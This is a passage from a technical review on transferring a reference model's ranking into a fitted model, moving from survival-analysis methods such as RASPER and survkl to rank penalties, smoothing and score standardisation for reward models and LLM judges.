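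A second version of the simulation added two covariates that the reference lacks, and the pattern was similar. In setting 3 of this version, for example, the error was 0.53 for the Kendall form, 0.55 for angle transfer and 0.93 for distance transfer.

Henderson doesn't report the number of internal cases, the noise level, or standard errors. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 therefore mean little, and the results don't show how scarce internal data must be before borrowing is worthwhile.

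### A nonlinear reference

Henderson's second simulation is closer to the situation of a developer with a neural judge. The internal outcomes still follow a weighted sum of the covariates, but the reference score multiplies curved functions of two covariates by an exponential. The exponent jumps by $11\theta_4$ when a third covariate exceeds 2, which happens in about 2% of cases. The paper doesn't give the values of $\theta_4$, but at 0.2 the jump would multiply those cases' scores by about nine.

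Distance and angle transfer need coefficients, and this reference has none, so Henderson fits a linear regression to the reference's scores and uses the resulting coefficients in both methods. Least squares is very sensitive to extreme scores, so a few cases beyond the jump can largely determine the third coefficient. In a ranking, the same cases occupy the top places, however large their scores are.

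RASPER with marginalized ranks had the lowest error in all six settings with a rank correlation above 0.40, tying with angle transfer in one. At a rank correlation of 0.65, its error was 0.67, compared with 0.77 for angle transfer, 0.85 for ridge and 0.86 for distance transfer. Using the simpler version of the ranks never raised the error by more than 0.01. In the two settings with rank correlations of 0.12 and 0.13, ridge and distance transfer were slightly better than RASPER.

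These results show that ranks summarize this kind of reference better than a linear fit to its scores does. They are weaker evidence for the rank penalty itself, because Henderson could have fitted the linear regression to the reference's ranks, which would have limited the influence of extreme scores, and then used angle transfer. The paper doesn't test that combination.

### The prostate cancer patients

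In the prostate cancer application, the reference and the fitted model have coefficients on very different scales. The reference's are all below 1 in absolute value, while many of the fitted model's, apparently measured in days, are in the tens or hundreds.

The internal data come from a cancer registry with 3,211 prostate cancer patients. Only 129 had received immunotherapy, and 79 of them met Henderson's other conditions. Some were still alive at their last follow-up, so their full survival times are unknown. Henderson therefore uses "pseudovalues" as outcomes. A patient's pseudovalue is $n$ times the mean survival estimated from all $n$ patients, minus $(n-1)$ times the mean estimated without that patient.

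The table compares the coefficients for high PSA and for poor performance status (an ECOG score of 2 or more). The reference's signs are reversed so that a negative number always means shorter survival.

| Method | PSA above 30 | ECOG 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | -0.74 | -0.65 |
| Least squares | -175.4 | 24.2 |
| Ridge | -106.5 | 11.0 |
| Distance transfer | -106.8 | 10.5 |
| Angle transfer | -169.2 | -122.9 |
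| RASPER, Spearman | -117.7 | 0.9 |
| RASPER, Kendall | -117.1 | -7.3 |

Distance transfer gives almost the same answer as ridge, because pulling a coefficient of about -100 toward -0.74 is practically the same as pulling it toward zero. The mismatch in scale makes this reference useless to distance transfer, and a reference with coefficients in the thousands would have been harmful.

Least squares implies that patients with poor performance status live longer. Henderson attributes this implausible result to the very small number of such patients in the data. RASPER moves the coefficient to about zero, and Henderson concludes that the Kendall form preserves the known role of performance status. That seems generous, since -7.3 is a tiny effect over 36 months. The coefficient for performance status (ECOG) is 88% as large as the PSA coefficient in the reference, 73% as large with angle transfer,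 and only 6% as large with the Kendall form of RASPER.

The rarity of these patients probably explains the difference. If 4 of the 79 had an ECOG score of 2 or more, only 300 of the 3,081 pairs would compare one of them with one of the other 75, so the coefficient for that feature would have little effect on the rank penalty. Angle transfer acts on the coefficient directly, however rare the feature is. A rank penalty may therefore transfer little about features that are rare in the fitted model's own data.

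At a negligible penalty weight, tau is about 0.45, so the fitted model already orders roughly 72% of pairs as the reference does. Agreement becomes very strong at large penalty weights. Henderson describes the gain in agreement over least squares and ridge at the cross-validated weight as noticeable but not dramatic.

The paper reports no prediction error on held-out patients for any method, so the application shows how the penalty changes a model but not whether the changes made its predictions more accurate.

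### Borrowing score differences

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *survkl*, describe software that borrows more than an ordering. It implements a method that Wang, Ye and colleagues developed in *Incorporating External Risk Information with the Cox Model under Population Heterogeneity* (2023). The fitted model is a Cox model, the standard regression for survival data, in which a patient's death rate is proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the patient's score. When someone dies, the model's probability that it would be patient $k$, out of everyone still under observation, is

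$$P(k)=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

With two patients, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The product of these probabilities over all the observed deaths is called the partial likelihood.

survkl puts the reference's scores into the same formula to obtain a second set of probabilities. It then maximises

$$\ell(\beta)-\eta\sum_k \mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\text{ref}}_k\,\|\,P^{\beta}_k\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the partial likelihood, the sum runs over the observed deaths, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight $\eta$ sets how strongly the reference counts.

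Multiplying all the reference's scores by a constant changes the probabilities survkl derives from them, though adding a constant does not. Two of the example patients in the previous section had reference scores of 1.42 and 1.14. Under survkl, these scores imply a 57% chance that the first man dies before the second. If the published formula had used units that made every score ten times larger, the chance would be 94%. RASPER would treat both versions of the formula identically.

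Wang and colleagues show that the method amounts to an ordinary Cox regression with altered data. At each death, it replaces the covariates $Z_k$ of the patient who died with a blend, $(Z_k+\eta\tilde Z_k)/(1+\eta)$, where $\tilde Z_k$ is an average over everyone still under observation, with weights proportional to $e^{s}$ from the reference. Standard software can therefore fit the model, without the $n^2$ comparisons that RASPER requires. The reference's scale enters through the weights, since larger score differences make the average depend more on the few patients with the highest scores.

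survkl also accepts clinical risk groups such as low, intermediate and high, which Shao and colleagues interpret as a ranking. But each group still needs a number, and the spacing of the numbers matters. A step of 1 between groups implies that the higher-risk patient in a pair dies first 73% of the time, and a step of 2 implies 88%.

Unlike RASPER, survkl has been tested on held-out patients. Shao and colleagues combined two trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The internal trial had 213 patients, 55 deaths and more than 20,000 gene measurements per patient, and the reference came from an earlier trial with 339 patients. The C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model orders correctly, was about 0.58 for the internal data alone and 0.67 for the reference alone. The combined model beat both over a range of values of $\eta$. It also improved the loss on held-out patients,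 which depends on the size of score differences as well as their order.

This was a favourable case for borrowing scores, because both trials recorded survival in the same disease and both models were on the log-hazard scale. Shao and colleagues' simulations also used Cox references throughout. They varied the reference's quality by changing its population and omitting covariates, and even the poorest reference helped on average when cross-validation chose $\eta$. None of the experiments tested a reference with the right ordering and a badly wrong scale. Lowering $\eta$ would then reduce the influence of the useful ordering along with that of the wrong scale.

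### Other choices of what to borrow

Some methods borrow even more than survkl. *External Risk Prediction Informed Bayesian Survival Analysis* (Jeon, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses survival probabilities from online calculators for advanced prostate cancer, so the absolute level of the predictions matters as well. Its main efficiency result assumes that the external predictions and the internal data come from the same underlying model. Henderson couldn't reasonably assume this, because the reference was built for patients on a different drug.

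The table lists the changes to a reference that each method ignores, provided that the analyst retunes the weights.

| Method | What it borrows | Changes to the reference that have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | predicted probabilities | none |
| Distance transfer, survkl | coefficients or score differences | adding a constant |
| Angle transfer | direction of the coefficients | adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number |
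| RASPER | ordering | any monotone transformation |

*Penalized regression with multiple sources of prior effects* (Rauschenberger, Landoulsi and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the reference's coefficients to fit the internal data while preserving their signs and order, then combines the result with a model that ignores the reference. This is a more careful kind of stacking, but it can still change the order of patients. In the prostate formula, a patient with visceral spread and poor performance status scores 1.14, and a patient with only high PSA scores 0.74. Cubing each coefficient, one of the adjustments the method allows, reverses their order by changing the first score to 0.39 and the second to 0.41.

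A weakness of both angle transfer and RASPER is that they treat the reference as exact. The Kendall penalty gives a pair that the reference barely separates the same weight as any other pair. *DUST* (Chakraborty, 2026) addresses the problem for directions. It replaces the single coefficient vector with a distribution over directions, which can come from refitting the reference on resampled data, and borrows more strongly when those directions agree. The internal data alone determine the size of the coefficients. RASPER has no equivalent, but a developer could get a similar distribution over rankings by running a judge several times.

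### The cost of discarding a correct scale

Borrowing only the ordering fell furthest behind distance transfer in Setting 1 of the first simulation, because the reference was identical to the true model. Distance transfer had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.45 for the Kendall form of RASPER and 0.63 for the Spearman form.

Only part of this gap is an unavoidable result of ignoring scale. Least squares has to estimate five coefficients. A method given their exact direction would have to estimate only one number, their overall size, so its error should be about a fifth as large. Angle transfer came fairly close to that, at 0.27. RASPER did much worse, even though the ordering of many cases almost determines the direction of a linear model. The smoothing is probably one reason. Smoothed agreement keeps rising a little as the gap widens between cases already in the right order, so a very large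 penalty weight stretches the coefficients.

Borrowing the ordering added much less error when the reference was good but imperfect. In the three other settings with a substantial rank correlation and a small distance, the Spearman form's error was 0.03 to 0.14 higher than distance transfer's. In the three settings with a substantial rank correlation and a large distance, it was 0.11 to 0.33 lower. A developer who doesn't know whether the scales match therefore has more to gain than to lose by borrowing the ordering, if the rank correlation is at least about 0.5.

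A rank penalty suits a judge that rates answers out of ten, because the judge's scale has no fixed relation to the reward model's. An earlier Bradley-Terry reward model trained on choices by similar raters may be a better source of score differences, since its differences already mean the same thing as the new model's. If it is unclear whether to borrow the ordering or the scores, the developer can fit both versions and compare them on held-out preferences.

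## Writing the penalty for a neural reward model or judge

To adapt Henderson's objective to a neural reward model, we can replace the squared error on patients' outcomes with the Bradley-Terry loss on human choices, and the repeated least-squares fits with gradient descent. The penalty should also compare answers only within a prompt, because adding the same constant to the scores of all of a prompt's answers doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

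### The loss and a training step

Let $H$ be the human choices and $Q$ a set of prompts for which the reference has scored several answers. For a prompt $x$ in $Q$, let $s_i=r_\theta(x,y_i)$ be the reward model's score for answer $i$, and let $P_x$ contain every pair $(i,j)$ in which the reference scores $i$ above $j$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1{|H|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in H}-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\frac1{|P_x|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_x}\varphi\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\nu}\right)$$

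The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with $y_w$ the answer a rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. In the second part, $\varphi$ is the cost of a pair as a function of its score gap, measured in smoothing widths. Two natural choices are

$$\varphi_{\log}(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})\qquad\qquad\varphi_{\text{sat}}(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{u}}$$

The log-loss $\varphi_{\log}$ keeps growing as a pair gets further out of order, while the saturating penalty $\varphi_{\text{sat}}$ levels off at 1. The average of $\varphi_{\text{sat}}$ over the pairs is one minus the smoothed share of concordant pairs.

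One training step looks like this, where `q` holds the reference's stored scores and `delta` is a threshold for near-ties:

```text
L_pref = mean over (x, y_w, y_l) in the human batch of
             log(1 + exp(-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))))

for each prompt x in the reference batch:
    s[i] = r(x, y[i])                  for i = 1..m
    P    = all (i, j) with q[i] - q[j] > delta
    if P is empty: skip x
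    R[x] = mean over (i, j) in P of phi((s[i] - s[j]) / nu)

L_rank = mean of R[x] over the prompts kept
take a gradient step on L_pref + lambda * L_rank
```

The reference's scores appear only in the line that builds the pairs, and the developer can compute them once before training. Dividing by the number of pairs stops prompts with many answers from dominating the penalty, since 4 answers make 6 pairs and 8 make 28.

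The answers in the reference batch need no human labels, so they can come from models that the human data don't cover, which could be valuable. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on answers from 17 language models and measured their rank agreement with a stronger reward model. On new prompts, one reward model's tau was 0.705 for answers from the same 17 language models but only 0.587 for answers from four other language models.

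A learned judge can use the same loss if it produces a score with a gradient. A judge that rates answers out of ten assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the average rating under those probabilities can serve as $s_i$. A judge that compares two answers directly has no scores, so the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the reference's choice, with no smoothing width. Its choices may not form a ranking, because it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

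### Ties and near-ties

A judge that rates in whole numbers will tie many pairs, and the simplest treatment is to leave those pairs out. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) did this for a robot reward model, a small network that scores camera images against a written goal. They trained it with the loss $\varphi_{\log}$ and a smoothing width of 2, using only the ordering implied by known reward functions for 24 simulated tasks. They excluded pairs with equal rewards, to avoid forcing the network to score two different states identically, and pairs whose rewards differed by less than 1% of the task's range. The network ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the reward difference was between 6% and 70% of the range, and did worse on closer pairs.

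If you instead add a tied pair in both directions, the effect depends on the penalty. The log-loss pulls the two scores together, because $\varphi_{\log}(u)+\varphi_{\log}(-u)$ is smallest at $u=0$. With the saturating penalty, $\varphi_{\text{sat}}(u)+\varphi_{\text{sat}}(-u)$ always equals 1, so the pair has no effect on the scores.

Near-ties are harder to handle. In the five-answer example, the judge gave B, C and D scores of 8.7, 8.6 and 8.5. A threshold of 0.15 drops the pairs B–C and C–D and keeps the other eight, of which only A–B is discordant. However, a threshold in points depends on the judge's scale, which the penalty is meant to leave out. The developer can avoid this by running the judge several times and weighting each pair by how consistently the judge orders it. If the judge puts $i$ above $j$ in 90% of runs, the pair can get a weight of $0.9-0.1=0.8$, and a pair that splits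 evenly gets a weight of zero.

Using the 90% as a soft label in the log-loss instead would be a mistake, because it would turn the penalty into a form of score matching. The loss $-0.9\log\sigma(u)-0.1\log\sigma(-u)$ is smallest where $\sigma(u)=0.9$, a gap of 2.2 smoothing widths, so the judge's consistency would determine the size of the gap.

### Equivalence with reference-labelled preferences

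With the log-loss and a smoothing width of 1, the penalty for a pair is

$$\lambda\,\varphi_{\log}(s_i-s_j)=-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i)-r_\theta(x,y_j)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a human choice of $y_i$ over $y_j$, multiplied by $\lambda$. Summing it over the reference-ordered pairs is the same as adding those pairs to the preference data with the reference's labels and a weight of $\lambda$ each. (With the averages used above, $\lambda$ is the total weight of the reference's labels relative to the human ones.) A developer who already mixes human and judge-labelled preferences is therefore using a rank penalty. A smoothing width $\nu$ other than 1 only changes how strong a preference a given reward gap counts as on the reference's pairs. At $\nu=0.5$, a gap of 1 counts as an 88% preference instead of 73%.

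The equivalence makes it possible to calculate how easily the reference overrules people. Suppose raters and the reference both judge one pair, the raters with a total weight of 1 and the reference with a weight of $\lambda$. If a share $p$ of the raters agrees with the reference, and the model can set this gap freely, the combined loss is smallest where

$$\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\frac{p+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

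The model adopts the reference's order when $\lambda>1-2p$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $p$ is the share of raters who choose the response the reference prefers. In the example, the reward model gave A a 33% chance against B, while the judge preferred A. If 33% of raters do choose A, any weight above 0.34 reverses the pair. A weight below 1 cannot reverse a pair on which the raters are unanimous.

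The same formula shows that the penalty worsens calibration. If 60% of raters agree with the reference, a weight of 0.5 raises the model's predicted preference to 73%, and a weight of 1 raises it to 80%. The ordering was already right without the penalty, so the penalty only makes the model overconfident.

Reference labels also contain less information than their number suggests. Eight scores generate 28 pairwise labels, and one badly misjudged answer can corrupt seven of them.

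### Penalties that saturate

The two choices of $\varphi$ treat badly misordered pairs very differently. The table gives the size of each penalty's gradient with respect to the score gap, in units of $1/\nu$. A negative gap means the pair is in the wrong order.

| Gap in smoothing widths | Log-loss | Saturating penalty |
|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| -2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
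| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

For a pair misordered by four widths, the log-loss gradient is more than fifty times larger than the saturating penalty's. The saturating penalty has the same gradient for that pair as for one four widths apart in the right order. It therefore mostly reorders pairs whose scores are already close, and has little effect where the fitted model strongly disagrees with the reference.

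This is an advantage when the reference makes mistakes. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which $\varphi(u)+\varphi(-u)$ is constant, as it is for $\varphi_{\text{sat}}$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, the expected penalty for a pair is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi_{\text{sat}}(u)+\varepsilon\,\varphi_{\text{sat}}(-u)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\varphi_{\text{sat}}(u)$$

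Random errors therefore weaken the penalty without changing which scores minimise it. With 40% of the labels wrong, it has a fifth of its original strength.

Nishimori and colleagues tested this on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually the preferred one. They trained reward models after flipping some of the labels and measured how often each model scored the larger digit higher:

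| Labels flipped | Log-loss | Saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% |

Language models were also trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. On one of the two datasets, with 40% of pairs flipped, the saturating loss gave a win rate of 60.7% against a fixed set of answers, compared with 55.5% for the log-loss.

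The theory assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair, but real errors depend on the pair, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a judge that favours long answers will consistently misorder the same kinds of pairs. The saturating penalty still limits how much disagreeing with such a judge on any one pair can add to the loss, but the penalty's minimum is no longer guaranteed to be in the right place.

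Nishimori and colleagues also point out that symmetric losses recover the ordering but not the preference probabilities. This is a drawback in a reward model's main loss but harmless in a rank penalty, because the probabilities come from the human choices.

Henderson's penalty takes the logarithm after averaging over pairs, whereas the log-loss takes it before. If $\tilde\kappa$ is the smoothed share of concordant pairs, the gradient of $-\log\tilde\kappa$ for each pair is the saturating gradient divided by $\tilde\kappa$. Individual pairs therefore still saturate, even though the total penalty can grow without limit when almost every pair is reversed. With two answers per prompt, each prompt has one pair, so taking a separate logarithm for each prompt gives the log-loss. A developer who copies Henderson's formula can therefore get either behaviour, depending on how many answers each logarithm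 covers.

If the reward model starts far from the reference, the smoothing width $\nu$ can start large and shrink later. For a pair with a gap of -2, the saturating gradient is 0.035 at $\nu=0.5$ and 0.098 at $\nu=2$. Starting with the log-loss and switching to the saturating penalty would serve the same purpose.

### Other ways to smooth a ranking

Both penalties compare pairs, so the computation they need grows with the square of the number of answers. Several methods avoid this by computing all the ranks at once in a differentiable form. They are most relevant to a Spearman penalty, which needs ranks, and to very long lists.

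*Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) defines soft ranks using the permutahedron, a shape whose corners are all the possible orderings of the numbers 1 to $n$ and which includes every point between them. The soft ranks are the point in this shape closest to the scores divided by a smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$. The computation sorts the scores and then averages neighbours that are too close together, which takes time proportional to $n\log n$. The penalty is half the squared distance between the soft ranks and the reference's ranks. Blondel and colleagues tested it with linear models on 21 ranking datasets. Adding the soft ranks improved Spearman's rho on 15, made little difference on 4 and lowered it on 2.

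For the five answers in the example, with $\varepsilon=1$ and 5 as the best rank, the soft ranks of B, A, D, C and E are 4.35, 3.65, 3.05, 2.95 and exactly 1. Answer E is so far below the others that its soft rank equals its hard rank, and a small change in its reward doesn't change that rank. If the reference had put E first, the penalty would be large, but its gradient with respect to E's reward would be exactly zero. Doubling $\varepsilon$ restores a gradient in this example. The pairwise log-loss doesn't have this problem at any width.

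Optimal transport matches the $n$ scores to $n$ evenly spaced positions with the least total movement. This sends the lowest score to the lowest position, the next to the second lowest, and so on. A smoothing term spreads each score's weight over several positions, and the score's average position is its soft rank. The standard algorithm makes repeated passes over an $n\times n$ table, so it takes more computation than the pairwise method.

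A learned sorter is a separate neural network, trained on artificial score vectors to output their ranks and then used in the loss with its weights frozen. It adds its own approximation error, which may be large for score vectors unlike those it was trained on.

Most of these methods date from 2019 and 2020, and some remain in use. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) presents software libraries with six soft sorting methods, including optimal transport and the permutahedron but no learned sorter. The default for ranks is NeuralSort, another method whose computation grows with the square of the list's length. On a consumer graphics card, the fastest of the six, a sorting network, sorted 4,096 numbers and computed gradients in 1 millisecond. A sorting network involves no learning; it is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps, each softened here by a logistic curve.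 NeuralSort took 37 milliseconds, and optimal transport was among the slowest.

A newer method, by Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*, is closest to Henderson's. Its soft rank is the same sum of smoothed comparisons, apart from a constant, but with a Laplace curve in place of the logistic one:

$$g(u)=\tfrac12e^{u}\ \text{ for }u\le 0,\qquad g(u)=1-\tfrac12e^{-u}\ \text{ for }u>0$$

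Because $e^{-(s_i-s_j)}$ splits into $e^{-s_i}\,e^{s_j}$, a running total over the sorted scores replaces the separate comparisons. This reduces the number of operations from order $n^2$ to order $n\log n$ without changing what the soft rank means. Henderson's definition allows any such curve, so LapSum could replace the 100 million comparisons that RASPER needs for 10,000 cases. The fitting algorithm would have to change, however, because it relies on the logistic curve. *Fast LapSum* (2026) extends the idea to picking the top few items from lists of up to a million.

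| Method | Cost for $n$ answers | Main drawback in a rank penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic curves | $n^2$ | memory for very long lists |
| Permutahedron | $n\log n$ | no gradient for well-separated answers |
| Optimal transport | $n^2$ per pass, many passes | slow |
| Learned sorter | depends on the network | approximate ranks |
| LapSum | $n\log n$ | specialised code |

A reward model rarely needs any of the alternatives to pairwise curves. With 16 answers per prompt there are only 120 pairs, and comparing them takes negligible time next to running a large language model on the 16 answers. Comparing every pair can even be faster on short lists. In an image-classification test by Blondel and colleagues with 100 scores per example, training took 16 hours with pairwise curves, 21 to 23 with the permutahedron and 29 with optimal transport. Part of the difference is because the permutahedron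 code ran on a CPU. Pairwise curves ran out of memory at about 2,500 scores per list, in batches of 128 lists.

### How scale returns

A rank penalty ignores the reference's scale, but a smooth one still depends on the size of the fitted model's gaps. For example, if a pair is already in the right order, with a gap of 0.5 and a smoothing width of 1, doubling the gap lowers the log-loss from 0.47 to 0.31 and the saturating penalty from 0.38 to 0.27, even though the order stays the same.

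Scaling up the rewards can lower the loss even when some pairs are in the wrong order. In the five-answer example, the average log-loss over the ten pairs is 0.343 at a smoothing width of 1. Doubling every reward lowers it to 0.306, even though A–B and C–D remain reversed and their gaps grow. At the original scores, the eight correctly ordered pairs contribute more than half of the total gradient. Reducing the width to 0.2 cuts their share to about 5%, but only while the rewards stay at their original scale.

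Blondel and colleagues describe the same property. When scaling a model's parameters also scales its scores, the model can absorb the smoothing parameter, and they didn't need to tune it in their ranking experiment. This is convenient for a model that only has to rank, but it means the penalty inflates a reward model's scores and distorts its preference probabilities.

Inflation is worse in reward models than in Henderson's setting. In RASPER, the smoothing width comes from an unpenalised fit, and the squared error rises quickly if the predictions become too spread out. The Bradley-Terry loss, however, limits inflation only where raters disagree, and human preference data usually contain one choice per pair. A large network can therefore fit most choices and then keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores. Hong and colleagues observed this in training without any rank penalty,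 where the distance between the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers grew steadily.

The reference's labels also form a consistent ranking. If the fitted model matches that ranking completely, widening the gaps between its scores always lowers the log-loss, so no finite set of scores minimises it. Score inflation therefore gets worse as the model agrees more closely with the reference.

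### Standardising within a prompt

The remedy is a penalty $R(s_1,\dots,s_m)$ that stays the same when all the scores for a prompt shift by a constant $b$ or stretch by a positive factor $a$:

$$R(as_1+b,\dots,as_m+b)=R(s_1,\dots,s_m)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $b$, and then with respect to $a$ at $a=1$ and $b=0$, gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i}=0\qquad\qquad\sum_{i=1}^m s_i\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i}=0$$

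The first equation means that a small step down the penalty's gradient in the scores doesn't change their mean. Together, the two equations mean that the step doesn't change their variance either, to first order. A network's parameters affect many answers at once, so an update can still change the spread as a side effect, but stretching the scores no longer lowers the penalty.

Standardising the scores achieves this. In the training step, the developer replaces each $s_i$ inside $\varphi$ with

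$$z_i=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_k(s_k-\bar s)^2}}$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean score for the prompt. The five rewards in the example become 0.58, 1.16, 0, 0.08 and -1.82 for A to E, and doubling the rewards leaves these values unchanged. The smoothing width is now a number of standard deviations. Paulus and colleagues standardise scores in their optimal-transport method for a similar reason, to make the smoothing independent of the scores' scale.

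The gradient has to pass through the mean and the standard deviation. Some programmers treat such statistics as constants to simplify the gradient, but then the second equation fails. Stretching the scores would still leave the penalty's value unchanged, but the gradient would keep pushing correctly ordered scores further apart. As the scores stretch, this push shrinks only in inverse proportion to their standard deviation, whereas without standardising it shrinks exponentially once the gaps are large.

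Standardising scores within each prompt needs at least three answers per prompt. Two different scores always become 1 and -1, whatever their gap, so the penalty has no gradient and can't correct their order. A developer with only two answers per prompt can instead divide by a standard deviation pooled over many prompts. This also helps when all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, since dividing by their own tiny standard deviation would magnify meaningless differences. The pooled version still prevents the penalty from stretching all the rewards together, but it can widen the gaps on one prompt relative to another.

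An extreme answer can also shrink the standardized gaps between the other answers. If E's reward fell from -2.5 to -10, the standard deviation would rise from 1.2 to 4.1, and the gap between A and B would shrink from 0.58 to 0.17 standard deviations. Dividing by the median distance between answers instead of the standard deviation would reduce this effect and preserve the two equations.

Standardising removes the effect of shifts and stretches, but not of other monotone transformations. Kim (2025), in *Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization*, considers soft ranks as a way to normalise a model's inputs and proves that soft ranks based on score gaps change under some monotone transformations. In one example, doubling a gap of 1 changes the output by 0.25. A measure unaffected by every monotone transformation would have to depend only on the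 hard ranks, so it would have no useful gradient as a penalty. A penalty with a useful gradient must therefore be somewhat sensitive to the gaps between the fitted model's scores.

### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong and colleagues propose another way to control the size of rewards. They add to the Bradley-Terry loss the square of the average reward over a batch, the group of examples used in one training step:

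$$\mathcal L_{\text{BSR}}=\left(\frac1{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big(r(x_i,y_{i,w})+r(x_i,y_{i,l})\big)\right)^2$$

The formula mainly fixes the zero point, though they describe it as a limit on extreme rewards. A pair with rewards of 5 and -5 contributes no more to the sum than a pair with 0.5 and -0.5. Averaged over random batches, the penalty equals $\mu^2+v/|B|$, where $\mu$ is the overall mean reward and $v$ is the variance of the pairs' average rewards. The second term discourages large differences between prompts, but only weakly in large batches. Neither term limits the gap between two answers to the same prompt, which a rank penalty inflates.

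The gradient printed in the first version of the paper doesn't match this formula. It is proportional to each answer's reward, like the gradient of a penalty on the average squared reward. That penalty would also limit the spread, by pulling every reward toward zero. It is unclear from the paper alone which of the two penalties produced its results.

The results are mixed. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the largest regularisation weight raised accuracy on the hardest pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easiest from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 70.1% to 70.0%.

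As written, sum-to-zero regularisation complements a standardised rank penalty. It sets the zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss and the standardised penalty don't fix, and it doesn't interfere with the ordering within a prompt.

Hong and colleagues also tried normalising the Bradley-Terry loss itself, dividing each reward difference by $\sqrt{r_w^2+r_l^2}$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. This did worse than the ordinary loss in every setting they tested. The normalised difference can't exceed $\sqrt2$, so the predicted preference can't exceed about 80%, even for a pair that every rater would order the same way. The loss on human preferences should therefore use the raw rewards, and only the rank penalty should standardise them.

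## The nearest tests on reward models and judges

Five papers from 2026 train reward models or judges on orderings, score gaps or scores that come either from another model or from the model's own comparisons of items. None tests a rank penalty toward a reference alongside a loss on the model's own preference data. They do provide evidence on whether a reference's score gaps add anything to its ordering and whether a model can learn from an ordering alone.

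### What score gaps add to a teacher's ordering

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the judgments of a larger language model, the teacher. They used GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B as teachers in separate runs. Four other models answered 10,000 prompts, and the teacher scored two answers to each prompt from 1 to 10. The baseline takes only the order of the two scores and uses it in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The paper's alternative is score matching:

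$$\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-(q_w-q_l)\big)^2$$

Here $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the teacher's scores for the better and the worse answer. The paper also tests three older losses on the same data. The results below are the percentages of pairs on two public benchmarks in which the reward model scored the better answer higher.

| Loss | Taken from the teacher | RewardBench (GPT-4o / Qwen3) | RM-Bench (GPT-4o / Qwen3) |
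|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | order | 70.3 / 71.8 | 55.9 / 56.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with the gap as a margin | order and gap | 70.4 / 72.8 | 56.3 / 60.2 |
| Bradley-Terry with soft labels | gap, as a probability | 71.6 / 72.5 | 56.8 / 57.9 |
| Squared error on gaps | gap | 72.7 / 75.7 | 57.3 / 59.5 |
| Squared error on single scores | score | 74.5 / 74.0 | 55.7 / 58.0 |

Every loss that uses the teacher's numbers does at least slightly better on RewardBench than the loss that uses only its ordering, and squared error on gaps gains 2.4 and 3.9 points. On RM-Bench, squared error gains mostly on the hardest pairs, where style favours the worse answer. With GPT-4o as the teacher, accuracy on those pairs rose from 13.6% to 19.0% but remained far below chance.

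This is evidence against discarding the scale, but the comparison changes the shape of the loss as well as the information in it. The soft-label loss sets the target probability at $\sigma(q_w-q_l)$, so its minimum is at a reward gap of $q_w-q_l$, the same target as in the squared error. The two losses therefore contain the same information, yet soft labels gained only 1.3 and 0.7 points on RewardBench. Much of the benefit of squared error seems to come from how it penalises misses. Squared error may also help by giving every pair a finite target, which prevents the score inflation that one-sided labels allow. Regressing every pair toward the same fixed gap would test this, but the paper does not include this experiment.

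The full method also has the teacher improve each rejected answer with small edits, which creates new pairs, and adds another loss term that trains the reward model to keep predicting the teacher's text. With both additions, RewardBench accuracy reaches 79.5% and 80.2%. Score gaps account for 2.4 of the 9.2 points gained with GPT-4o and 3.9 of the 8.4 gained with Qwen3-14B.

The rewritten pairs also show how much a teacher's gaps depend on the prompt. When the teacher scored an original and its rewrite together, it often gave them the same or nearly the same score. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave it the original's score and the edit history, which produced clearer gaps and raised RewardBench accuracy from 75.8% to 78.7%. The intended order of these pairs was already clear, since the teacher wrote one answer to improve on the other. The paper doesn't report the natural comparison of training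 on that order alone.

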